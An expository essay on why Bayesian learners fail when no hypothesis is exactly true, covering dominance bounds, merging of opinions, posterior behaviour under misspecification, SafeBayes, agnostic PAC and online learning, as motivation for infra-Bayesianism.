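# Non-realizability and the grain-of-truth problem as motivation for infra-Bayesianism

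## Priors, environments and the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how its data arise, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights as data come in. A learning problem is realizable when one of those hypotheses is exactly true, and non-realizable (or misspecified) when all of them are false. Most of the theorems used to justify Bayesian learning cover only the realizable case. Game theorists who study players learning about one another call the same condition a grain of truth, meaning that the prior puts some positive weight, however small, on what is really going on. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, is a mathematical framework for learners that cannot meet this condition.

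### Agents, environments and regret

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o. The history h is the list of all actions and observations so far. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, gives the example of a bird in front of some levers, where a hidden mechanism either drops seeds or does nothing. Two levers, A and B, are enough here.

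An environment is a rule μ(o | h, a) that gives the probability of the next observation o, given the history h and the latest action a. In one possible environment, lever A drops seeds 70% of the time and lever B 40%, whatever the bird did before. The probabilities can also depend on the history. One of Gelb's levers always drops seeds unless the bird's previous press was on the same lever, in which case it drops them half the time.

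A policy is a rule π(a | h) that gives the probability of the agent's next action a after every history h. "Toss a coin to choose the lever" and "press the lever with the better record" are both policies. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every finite history, which is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations.

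Loss measures how badly things went. Let the loss ℓ be 1 at a step without seeds and 0 at a step with them. Over a whole lifetime the total is

L = (1 − γ) · (ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The factor in front keeps L between 0 and 1.

Regret compares a policy with the best one for the environment in question:

Reg(π, μ) = (expected L of π in μ) − (lowest expected L of any policy in μ).

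In the 70/40 environment, pressing A forever has an expected loss of 0.30 and tossing a coin has 0.45, so the coin-tosser's regret is 0.15.

The bird does not know which environment it faces, so it needs a hypothesis class M = {ν₁, ν₂, …}, a set of environments it considers possible. Say there are two: under ν₁ lever A is the 70% lever and B the 40% one, and under ν₂ it is the other way round. The prior is a set of positive weights w(ν) that sum to 1, here one half each. Averaging the hypotheses by their weights gives the Bayesian mixture,

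ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h),

where ν(h) is the probability under ν of the observations in h, given the actions in h. The posterior, the weight after seeing h, is then

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h).

If the bird presses A and seeds fall, the weight on ν₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it minimizes expected loss in the mixture ξ.

### Why no prior covers everything

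The bird's problem is realizable if the true environment μ is ν₁ or ν₂. If the levers' behavior depends on the last press, the problem is non-realizable. Updating with the posterior formula cannot fix this, because a hypothesis that starts with weight zero keeps weight zero after any amount of evidence.

Putting every environment into the class cannot ensure that the true one has positive prior weight. At most n hypotheses can have a weight of 1/n or more, so only countably many can have positive weight. But there are uncountably many environments, because there are uncountably many infinite bit strings, and each defines an environment that outputs that string regardless of what the agent does.

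A second argument, which does not depend on counting, uses a construction due to Shane Legg that Leike (2016) gives in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. For any learner that forecasts bits, one can build a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the learner considers less likely. The learner never assigns the correct bit a probability above one half, so it errs at least half the time, forever. Yet the sequence is deterministic, and a forecaster who knew the rule would make no errors. Results of this kind, called no-free-lunch theorems, show that a learner that succeeds in some environments must fail in others. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives them as the reason every learner must begin from a class smaller than the set of all possibilities.

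### What a grain of truth buys

Set actions aside for a moment and consider a forecaster who watches a sequence x₁, x₂, … drawn from μ. If μ is in the class with weight w, then the mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w · μ. Dropping the other terms can only make the sum smaller, so for every event E

ξ(E) ≥ w · μ(E).

This is the dominance inequality, and nearly all the good properties of Bayesian forecasting follow from it. With w = 1/1000, an event whose true probability is 0.9 has a probability of at least 0.0009 under the mixture. Although this bound is small, the inequality is strong because it holds for events of any length, including the exact sequence of the first million observations.

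To see what follows, score forecasts by log loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Summed over n rounds, the log loss of the mixture is −ln ξ(x₁…xₙ), and that of a forecaster who knows μ is −ln μ(x₁…xₙ). The difference is the price of not knowing the truth, and by dominance

ln [ μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ] ≤ ln (1/w).

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound is the same for any number of rounds. For w = 1/1000, the learner's total excess loss never exceeds about 6.9, which is an average of at most 0.000007 per round over a million rounds.

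The bound also limits how often the forecasts can be far off. Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows that the expected squared gaps between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities sum to at most ln(1/w). So if w = 1/1000, the expected number of rounds in which the probability for a given symbol is wrong by more than 0.1 is below about 690, even over an infinite sequence. If the true sequence is deterministic, each wrong guess at least halves the ratio of ξ to μ, which can never fall below 1/1000, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

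The truth need not be a member of the class for this to work. Hutter points out that the bounds still hold if μ is a finite weighted average of members, or if some member is so close to μ that the total divergence between the two stays below a constant c, in which case c is added to the bound. The second condition is strict because the divergence has to stay bounded over the entire future. A hypothesis that puts a coin's bias at 0.50 when it is really 0.51 incurs only about 0.0002 units of extra log loss per flip, but this adds up to 200 after a million flips and keeps growing, so even a small error breaks the guarantee if it persists.

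### Merging of opinions

Small average loss is compatible with odd beliefs about the distant future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved something stronger in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* introduces their theorem through two people who hold different priors and watch the same stream of data: will their probabilities eventually agree? Let one of them be the Bayesian with mixture ξ and let the other know μ. Suppose that every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with μ-probability 1,

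the largest gap |ξ(E | x₁…xₙ) − μ(E | x₁…xₙ)| over all events E tends to 0 as n grows.

A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the condition, since by dominance ξ(E) = 0 implies μ(E) = 0. The condition applies to all events, including those that no finite amount of data could settle. Leike's example is the claim that all ravens are black. If the true process never produces a raven of another colour, a learner with a grain of truth becomes ever more certain that none will appear, even though it has seen only finitely many ravens.

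*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the absolute continuity condition is essentially necessary for this kind of merging. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) observes that, on a Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns a Bayesian's own beliefs, since it says that one forecaster is certain the other's forecasts will converge to hers. This certainty is not evidence that she is right, because a Bayesian gives probability 1 to the truth being in her class whether or not it is, and so is equally sure of learning the truth in both cases.

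The textbook example of successful learning is Laplace's rule of succession. Someone watches flips of a coin with a fixed unknown bias and starts from a uniform prior over all biases. After s heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 0.667, and 700 in a thousand give 701/1002, or 0.6996. By the law of large numbers the forecast converges to the true bias, whatever it is. (The coin has to behave like a coin, though; on some patterned sequences the rule never settles down.)

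This is a slightly weaker success than the theorem describes, because the theorem's condition is not quite met. A uniform prior gives no single bias positive probability, so although the class contains the truth, the prior has no grain of it in the strict sense. The excess log loss therefore does not stay bounded. According to Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, it grows for classes like this one as ½ ln n per unknown parameter. This rate again follows from dominance. After n flips the data determine the bias to within roughly 1/√n, the prior weight on a window of that width is also about 1/√n, and the logarithm of its inverse is ½ ln n. That comes to about 7 after a million flips, give or take a constant, which is negligible per flip. Full merging, however, does fail. If the true bias is 0.7, the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.7" has true probability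 one, but it has probability zero under Laplace's prior after any number of flips. Leike notes that no prior merges in the full sense with every possible coin.

### What an agent does not observe

When the learner acts, the data depend on its actions, and merging applies only to the data its own policy produces. Suppose the bird knows that lever A gives a seed 60% of the time and thinks lever B is equally likely to give one 90% or 10% of the time, so it expects a seed from B 50% of the time. If the bird cares only about the next seed, it presses A, learns nothing about B, and so keeps pressing A forever. If B's true rate is 90%, the bird has a grain of truth with weight one half and its forecasts about A are perfect, but it gets 0.3 fewer seeds per press on average than it would from B. Leike proves more generally that a learner with a grain of truth comes to correctly estimate the value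 of the policy it follows, which leaves open whether another policy would do better.

A discount factor γ close to 1 helps an agent, at least where mistakes can be undone. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls a class of environments learnable if some family of policies has regret that shrinks to zero in every member as γ approaches 1. He shows that if a countable class is learnable, then Bayes-optimal policies learn it too, for any prior that gives every member positive weight. Much as in the dominance argument, the prior-weighted average of the regrets contains the term w · Reg(π, μ) and no negative terms, so regret in the true environment μ is at most 1/w times the average. This factor is much larger than the ln(1/w) in a forecaster's bound. For a weight of 1/1000, it is 1000 rather than 6.9. Some classes are not learnable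 at all. If the first action leads forever to heaven in one environment and forever to hell in its mirror image, no policy has low regret in both, even though the truth is one of only two hypotheses.

### The broadest Bayesian designs

If the guarantees hold only when the truth is in the class, it makes sense to choose the largest class that a prior can cover. Ray Solomonoff did this in 1964. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian forecasting over all computable sequence models, with weights that favour short programs. A model μ whose shortest program is K(μ) bits long has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) applies the log-loss derivation above to this mixture and obtains a total excess loss of roughly K(μ) bits. If a process can be specified in 500 bits, the forecaster's excess loss over all time is therefore about 500 bits. For deterministic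 sequences, Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a matching bound on the total amount by which the forecasts fall short of certainty.

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to extend the idea to agents. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the same kind of mixture, taken over environments, with rewards in place of losses. Neither design is computable.

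Hutter considers the assumption that a class this large contains the truth "not a serious constraint", and Leike calls it weak, adding that nothing in current physics suggests an incomputable universe. Kosoy and Appel disagree, because any learner that someone could build has limited computing power and operates in a world more complex than itself. They raised the problem for alignment theory, the study of how AI systems could reliably do what people want, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Appel signed with the pen name Diffractor. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", and that any proof of an AI system's good behaviour would have to deal with the case where this belief is false. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues start from the same objection in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement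 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), and present what they describe as the first working implementation of infra-Bayesianism.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can express a partial claim, such as "every second bit is 0", and leave the other bits unconstrained. The agent keeps a prior over such hypotheses and picks the policy with the best expected result in the worst case those hypotheses allow.

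## What Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false

Posterior weights sum to 1 whatever the data, so when evidence counts against one hypothesis, the weight it loses goes to others, even if all of them are false. Theorists understand best where the weight ends up when the data are independent and identically distributed, which means that each observation is a separate draw from one fixed distribution P. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. These are the ones closest to P in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a hypothesis Q is

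D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ],

summed over the possible observations x. This is the extra log loss per observation that a forecaster who uses Q can expect, compared with one who knows P. It is zero only if Q equals P.

The posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the true distribution P because small differences in fit accumulate over many observations. Each observation x multiplies the odds of Q₁ against Q₂ by Q₁(x)/Q₂(x). The logarithm of this factor is on average D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q₁ is closer to P, this average is positive, so the log odds in favour of Q₁ grow in proportion to the number of observations.

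Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, and gives them equal weight. The true rate is 60%. Then

D(0.6‖0.8) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105,

D(0.6‖0.2) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.382.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. The learner is almost certain of a false hypothesis and will keep forecasting 80% heads. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) use these two coins to show that misspecification also slows learning. After 50 flips at a true rate of 60%, there is still about a one in ten chance that the learner finds the 20% coin at least as likely as the 80% coin. If the true rate were 80%, that chance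 would be negligible.

If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth and the posterior never settles. The odds are 4 to the power of heads minus tails. After 10,000 flips, heads and tails differ by 100 or more about a third of the time, which makes the odds more than 10⁶⁰ to 1 in favour of one hypothesis, even though the other is just as close to the truth. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* presents this case as an objection to Bayesian inference in science, since more data tend to confirm a false model. Berk had already shown by example that the posterior need not converge when several hypotheses are tied for closest to the truth.

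Exact ties are unusual, however. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior settles on one point, even if the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result that also covers classes with infinitely many parameters. The result requires that the prior put enough weight near the closest hypothesis and that the class not be too complex for the amount of data. In one application, a statistician who fits a curve under the false assumption that the errors are normally distributed can still learn the right curve.

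### Data that never settle

Kleijn and van der Vaart assume independent draws throughout. Laplace's rule of succession, which learns the bias of a real coin, shows what can happen when draws are not independent. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the rule to two deterministic sequences. If heads and tails alternate, the estimate settles at 1/2, the best any coin hypothesis can do. The learner misses the pattern and incurs a log loss of about 0.69 per flip, but it correctly estimates the long-run share of heads.

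The other sequence comes in blocks of doubling length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of the block of 64 heads, there have been 85 heads in 127 flips, so Laplace's rule gives another head a probability of 86/129, which is exactly 2/3. The next 128 flips are all tails. The forecast probability of heads stays above 1/2 for the first 43 of them and drops to 86/257, or about 1/3, by the end of the block. Then 256 heads bring it back to 2/3. The estimate keeps swinging this widely because each block is longer than all the earlier ones combined. Meanwhile, the posterior's standard deviation falls from about 0.04 after 127 flips to 0.0005 after a million, so the learner grows more confident in estimates that the next block will overturn.

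The damage is smaller than this suggests when measured by total log loss. Laplace's rule never does much worse than a forecaster who always assigns probability 1/2, and this guarantee holds for every individual sequence. But the learner misses an easy gain, because no coin hypothesis can express the rule "the next flip will match the last", which would fail only 19 times in the first million flips.

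Kosoy objects that the reassuring theorems rely on data that settle. On AXRP, Kosoy granted that some guarantees for misspecified priors exist if the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that everything converges to a stationary probability distribution, but called this "a very strong assumption" that fails in realistic cases. Physical systems converge in this way when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium, but for the universe as a whole that equilibrium is heat death, which comes after everything interesting has happened.

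This is a fair description of the theorems. Requiring independent, identically distributed data is even stricter than requiring ergodic data, and the doubling blocks show that some such requirement is needed, because no single coin stays closest if the share of heads never settles. But the argument from heat death goes too far, because a learner needs only the averages that matter to its own hypotheses to settle. Strict alternation does not converge to a stationary distribution in Kosoy's rough sense, since the next flip is always certain and differs from the last, but Laplace's rule still handles it because the share of heads converges. Dice also give steady frequencies in a universe far from equilibrium. The objection therefore matters little for a forecaster with one narrow, repetitive task. It matters much more for a learner meant for the world at large, and more still if that learner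 acts, since its data then change whenever its policy does.

### When a good hypothesis loses

The posterior can stay away from the best hypothesis forever, even when the data are independent. Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004) for a learner that predicts a yes-or-no label from an infinite list of yes-or-no features. Each hypothesis uses one feature as its guess and assumes the guess has the same chance of being wrong on every example.

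In one version of the construction, feature 0 is wrong 20% of the time. The other features are always right on "easy" examples but no better than coin tosses on "hard" ones, which make up 70% of the total, so each is wrong 35% of the time overall. Every hypothesis is false, including the one for feature 0, because the labels depend on the features in a way that no single feature captures. Still, a sensible learner should end up relying on feature 0.

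The Bayesian learner does not come to favor feature 0, because with infinitely many bad features, some will have a perfect record by luck. After m examples, about 0.7m of which are hard, the probability that a given bad feature has been right every time is about 2^(−0.7m), so one such feature is likely to appear among the first 2^(0.7m) or so. Grünwald and Langford use a prior that falls off slowly, roughly as 1/k for the k-th feature, so the lucky feature has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.7m). Multiplying by the likelihood barely reduces this weight, because the feature has made no errors. Feature 0 starts with a large weight, but a hypothesis with a 20% error rate gives the observed labels a probability of only about 2^(−0.72m), so for large m the lucky feature has the greater posterior weight.

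The lucky feature is as unreliable on new examples as the other bad features. As its record worsens, others take its place, so the learner's error rate stays at 35% or more, even if feature 0 began with 99% of the prior weight. (For a learner that averages over the whole posterior, the proof uses bad features that are slightly worse than coin tosses on hard examples.) The largest gap the theorem establishes is about 16 percentage points, between 20% and 36%.

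This is compatible with the consistency theorems, which typically require a class that is either simple or convex (every mixture of hypotheses is itself a hypothesis). The class here is neither. The data do contain enough information to find the best classifier, and Grünwald and Langford prove that a different method finds it. That method adds a penalty of √[(ln(1/w) + ln m) / 2m] to each hypothesis's observed error rate, where w is the hypothesis's prior weight, and chooses the hypothesis with the lowest total. The lucky feature then scores about 0.49 and feature 0 only a little over 0.20.

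Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression. They simulated an outcome that depended on four variables plus random noise, and gave the learner a class of linear models with up to 50 variables. They set all the variables and the outcome to exactly zero in about half of the data points, chosen by a fair coin. The models assume equally strong noise at every point, but these points had none. They still fit the true relationship perfectly, so they ought to help the learner.

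In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations, the model class contained the true relationship but made a wrong assumption about the noise. The hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence also contained that relationship. Yet the posterior favoured models with far too many variables, and up to about 100 data points the average squared error was roughly three times that of the best hypothesis. The learner then recovered slowly, and even more slowly when the class allowed 100 variables. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence that with unlimited variables the learner would never recover, though simulations cannot prove it. When the noise assumption was correct, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well with either class.

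Over the same data, the learner's log loss remained good. Andrew Barron's 1998 bound limits how far a Bayesian mixture's expected total log loss can exceed the best hypothesis's, even if every hypothesis is false. In this experiment, the allowed excess after n points is about 3 ln n plus a constant, and the first term is roughly 14 when n is 100. Low log loss and high squared error can occur together because a mixture may be unlike any of its members. For example, an equal mixture of the 20% and 80% coins forecasts 50% heads, which is perfect for a fair coin although both hypotheses are wrong. In the regression, a mixture of poor models could match the uneven noise better than any single model, while its central forecasts were still bad.

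The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to make the learner respond less strongly to data. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

w(ν | data) ∝ w(ν) · ν(data)^η.

With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. In the two-coin example, η = 0.4 reduces the odds after 100 flips from a trillion to one to about 65,000 to one. The SafeBayes algorithm tries several values of η on the data so far. For each, it calculates the expected log loss of a forecaster who draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior at every step, and keeps the value with the lowest total. This penalizes a posterior spread over hypotheses that disagree, even if their averaged forecast is good.

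In a related experiment with polynomial curves, SafeBayes chose a learning rate η of about 0.4. In the main experiments it did almost as well as ordinary updating when the model was correct, and far better when the model was wrong. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion gave values near 1 and did not help. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their data were "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same problem. Grünwald had earlier proved that SafeBayes finds the closest hypothesis, but the proof requires independent data and a limit on how sharply the hypotheses can disagree, so it does not cover the doubling blocks.

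### Adding hypotheses later

Ordinary Bayesian updating does not let a learner add new hypotheses when the old ones fail, as people do, because anything outside the original class has weight zero. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism that allows this. In one version, the learner reserves part of its prior for a catch-all hypothesis that stands for everything nobody has thought of yet. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the learner gives it a share of the reserve and then calculates its posterior from all the data so far.

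Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, studied a Bayesian learner that adds hypotheses over time. They found that once the true hypothesis has joined the class, the learner's next-step forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if it adds only finitely many more hypotheses. If it keeps adding new ones, convergence can fail.

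Suppose the coin is fair, and the learner gives this hypothesis half the prior and reserves the other half for hypotheses that arrive later. False hypotheses then keep arriving, each constructed to fit all past flips perfectly and to make a biased forecast of the next one. The i-th gets a fraction 2^(−i) of the original reserve, so the reserve never runs out. The tenth therefore has a prior weight of only 2^(−11). But if it arrives after 100 flips, it gives those flips probability 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them 2^(−100). The false hypothesis then outweighs the true one by 2⁹⁰ to one and biases the learner's next forecast. This happens with every new hypothesis if the gaps between arrivals are long enough.

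The problem arises because new hypotheses get credit for data they were designed to fit. Sterkenburg and de Heide remove this credit by treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past as well as the learner did. The tenth new hypothesis would then start with a weight of about 1/2000 and could gain more only through later forecasts. They prove that, with this rule and a limited reserve, next-step forecasts converge with probability 1 once the truth is in the class. They conjecture that the same is true of forecasts further ahead.

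The guarantee begins only when someone proposes the exact truth. Until then, the learner's class remains misspecified, however often it grows. Sterkenburg and de Heide deliberately leave aside where new hypotheses come from. In a comment on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Kosoy argues that no one will ever propose the exact truth about the real universe, because it is "extremely implausible" that a class people can specify and a learner can feasibly learn from would contain an exact description of it.

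## Learning guarantees that do not assume a true hypothesis

A learner whose hypothesis class leaves out the exact truth can still try to do about as well as the best hypothesis in the class. An agnostic guarantee is a theorem that bounds how much worse the learner does than that hypothesis, without assuming that any hypothesis in the class is true. David Haussler formalized the idea for classification in 1992.

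### Classification from samples

*Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) uses the example of a social media site that wants to sort posts into appropriate and inappropriate. Suppose the site has m labelled posts, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and N candidate classifiers. A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new post from the same distribution. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the question is how large m must be for the learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is within ε of the lowest error among the N candidates.

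Suppose first that one of the N classifiers is perfect. The learner can then choose any classifier that makes no errors on the sample. A classifier with an error above ε survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are fewer than N such classifiers, so the chance that any of them survives is below N · e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(N/δ).

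If no classifier is perfect, the learner chooses the one with the fewest errors on the sample. Its error is within ε of the best as long as every observed error rate is within ε/2 of the true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given classifier's observed rate misses by more than that with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding this up over N classifiers gives

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2N/δ).

For N = 1000, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the first formula gives 991 examples and the second about 212,000. Without the constants and δ, they reduce to ln(N)/ε, or about 690, and ln(N)/ε², or about 69,000.

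The extra factor of 1/ε arises because comparing two error rates takes more examples than checking whether one is zero. When a perfect classifier exists, the learner can rule out any other classifier after it makes one error, and a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time makes its first error after about 100 examples on average. But if the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time, the learner has to distinguish it from one that is wrong 31% of the time. After 1000 examples, each observed error rate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the gap. The standard deviation shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples, so a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples.

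For an infinite class, ln N is infinite, so the VC dimension d takes its place. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, linear thresholds through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the sample size is d/ε in the realizable setting and d/ε² in the agnostic setting. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) notes that a class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable in the agnostic sense exactly when it is learnable in the realizable sense, so dropping the assumption of a true hypothesis requires more data but does not make a learnable class unlearnable.

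The required sample can grow as 1/ε² even when the labels are not random, because a sufficiently complicated rule looks like noise on inputs the learner has not yet seen. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) consider noiseless labels that follow a fixed rule outside the class. The sample size then depends on the largest number of inputs on which two members of the class disagree. If this number is finite, a learner that memorizes some of the labels it has seen needs a sample that grows only as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. If it is infinite, the sample must still grow as 1/ε², as Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner had shown in 2014.

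### Prediction one round at a time

These results all assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, so they do not cover sequences like the doubling blocks of heads and tails. Online learning theory also drops that assumption. In each of T rounds, N experts predict 0 or 1, and the learner makes its own prediction and then sees the right answer. An expert can be a fixed hypothesis or any other forecasting method.

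If one of N experts is perfect, the learner can use the halving algorithm. It keeps only the experts that have made no mistakes and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong too, and it removes them. The perfect expert always stays, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With 1000 experts, that is at most nine, the same bound as for a Bayesian learner that gives a deterministic truth a prior weight of 1/1000.

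If every expert is sometimes wrong, the halving algorithm may end up with no experts at all. The exponential weights algorithm, which goes back to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, reduces an expert's influence after a mistake instead of removing the expert:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, predict 1 with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by experts that predict 1.
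3. After seeing the answer, multiply the weight of each expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a learning rate.

To see why this works, consider the total weight, which starts at N. If the best expert makes M mistakes, its final weight is e^(−ηM), so the total cannot fall below that. But the total does fall whenever the learner is likely to be wrong. If the experts that are wrong in some round hold a share p of the weight, the learner errs with probability p, and the logarithm of the total changes by at most −ηp + η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

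expected mistakes ≤ M + ln(N)/η + ηT/8.

With a small η, the learner is slow to abandon bad experts, which makes the second term large. With a large η, it overreacts to single mistakes, which makes the third term large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

expected mistakes ≤ M + √(½ T ln N).

With 1000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives η ≈ 0.074, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 7%. If the best expert is wrong 3000 times, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 3186. Over a million rounds, the bound on expected regret is 1858 mistakes, or less than 0.2% of rounds. The bound holds for every sequence of answers, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm, as long as the adversary fixes each answer before the learner randomizes. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no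 algorithm can improve on this growth rate in the worst case, though regret can stay constant on easier data.

The learner pays much less if some expert is nearly right. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, give a version of the bound for a learner that knows in advance that the best expert will make at most M mistakes. With a suitable η, its expected mistakes are at most

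M + √(2M ln N) + ln N.

For M = 100 and N = 1000, this bound is about 144, regardless of the number of rounds. So a class in which every hypothesis is slightly wrong is not much worse than one that contains a true hypothesis.

### Infinite classes and Littlestone dimension

The bounds above are useless with infinitely many hypotheses, because ln N is infinite. In 1988 Littlestone found the right replacement for ln N in the realizable case, the Littlestone dimension. It is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best possible learner to make. The adversary picks an input, waits for the learner's prediction and declares it wrong, which it can do as long as some hypothesis in the class agrees with all the answers given so far.

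Some infinite classes have a small Littlestone dimension. Suppose each hypothesis labels exactly one whole number 1 and all the others 0. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 makes at most one mistake, so the dimension is 1. Other classes are easy to learn from random samples but impossible to learn online. Suppose each hypothesis labels x as 1 if it is above some threshold, which can be any real number. This class has VC dimension 1, but the adversary can keep choosing an input in the middle of the range where the threshold may still lie, and force a mistake every time.

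Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves the best possible mistake bound for any class with finite Littlestone dimension. For each possible label, it finds the hypotheses that would remain if that label were correct, and it predicts the label whose remaining set has the higher dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one.

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz showed that the same dimension also governs the agnostic case. They could not treat every hypothesis as an expert, since there may be infinitely many. Instead, each of their experts runs Littlestone's algorithm on the inputs but reverses its prediction in a preset list of rounds, and treats the resulting predictions as the true labels. If d is the Littlestone dimension, the lists need at most d rounds. This is because Littlestone's algorithm would make at most d mistakes on labels produced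 by any hypothesis h, and the expert that reverses exactly those predictions reproduces h perfectly. There are only about T^d such lists, so exponential weights over these experts gives a regret of at most about

√(½ d T ln T).

For d = 1 and T = 10,000 that is about 215 mistakes. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below √(dT/8), which left a gap of order √(ln T) between the two bounds. Alon and colleagues closed this gap in 2021 for yes-or-no labels. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) extends the optimal rate, √(dT), to any number of labels, including infinitely many.

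### Bayesian forecasts on arbitrary sequences

Bayesian forecasters have an agnostic guarantee of their own, and under log loss it is stronger than the one for exponential weights. The dominance inequality, ξ ≥ w · ν, holds for every hypothesis ν in the class, whether or not ν is true. Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln ν(x₁…xₙ) + ln(1/w)

for every sequence x₁…xₙ. As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out, the mixture therefore predicts well whenever any hypothesis in the class does.

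For example, if a learner gives equal weight to a 20% coin and an 80% coin, its total log loss on any sequence of flips exceeds that of the better coin by at most 0.69. On the doubling blocks, suppose the learner gives a weight of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that each flip matches the last with probability 0.999. This hypothesis is false because the sequence is deterministic, but the learner's total log loss over a million flips is still at most about 1140, compared with 693,000 for a forecaster who always predicts 50%.

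Kakade and Ng (2004), in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, proved similar bounds for models with continuous parameters, where no single hypothesis has positive weight. Take Bayesian logistic regression with n parameters, a standard normal prior on each, and input vectors of length at most 1. Compared with any fixed parameter vector θ, the learner's excess log loss after T rounds is at most

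‖θ‖²/2 + (n/2) · ln(1 + T/n).

With 10 parameters and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 35. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the data.

Bayesian updating is a special case of exponential weights. If an expert's loss is −ln ν(x), multiplying its weight by e^(−η · loss) is the same as multiplying it by ν(x)^η, and η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. The regret stays constant instead of growing as √T because the forecaster can announce the mixture's probability, which a forecaster who has to predict 0 or 1 cannot do.

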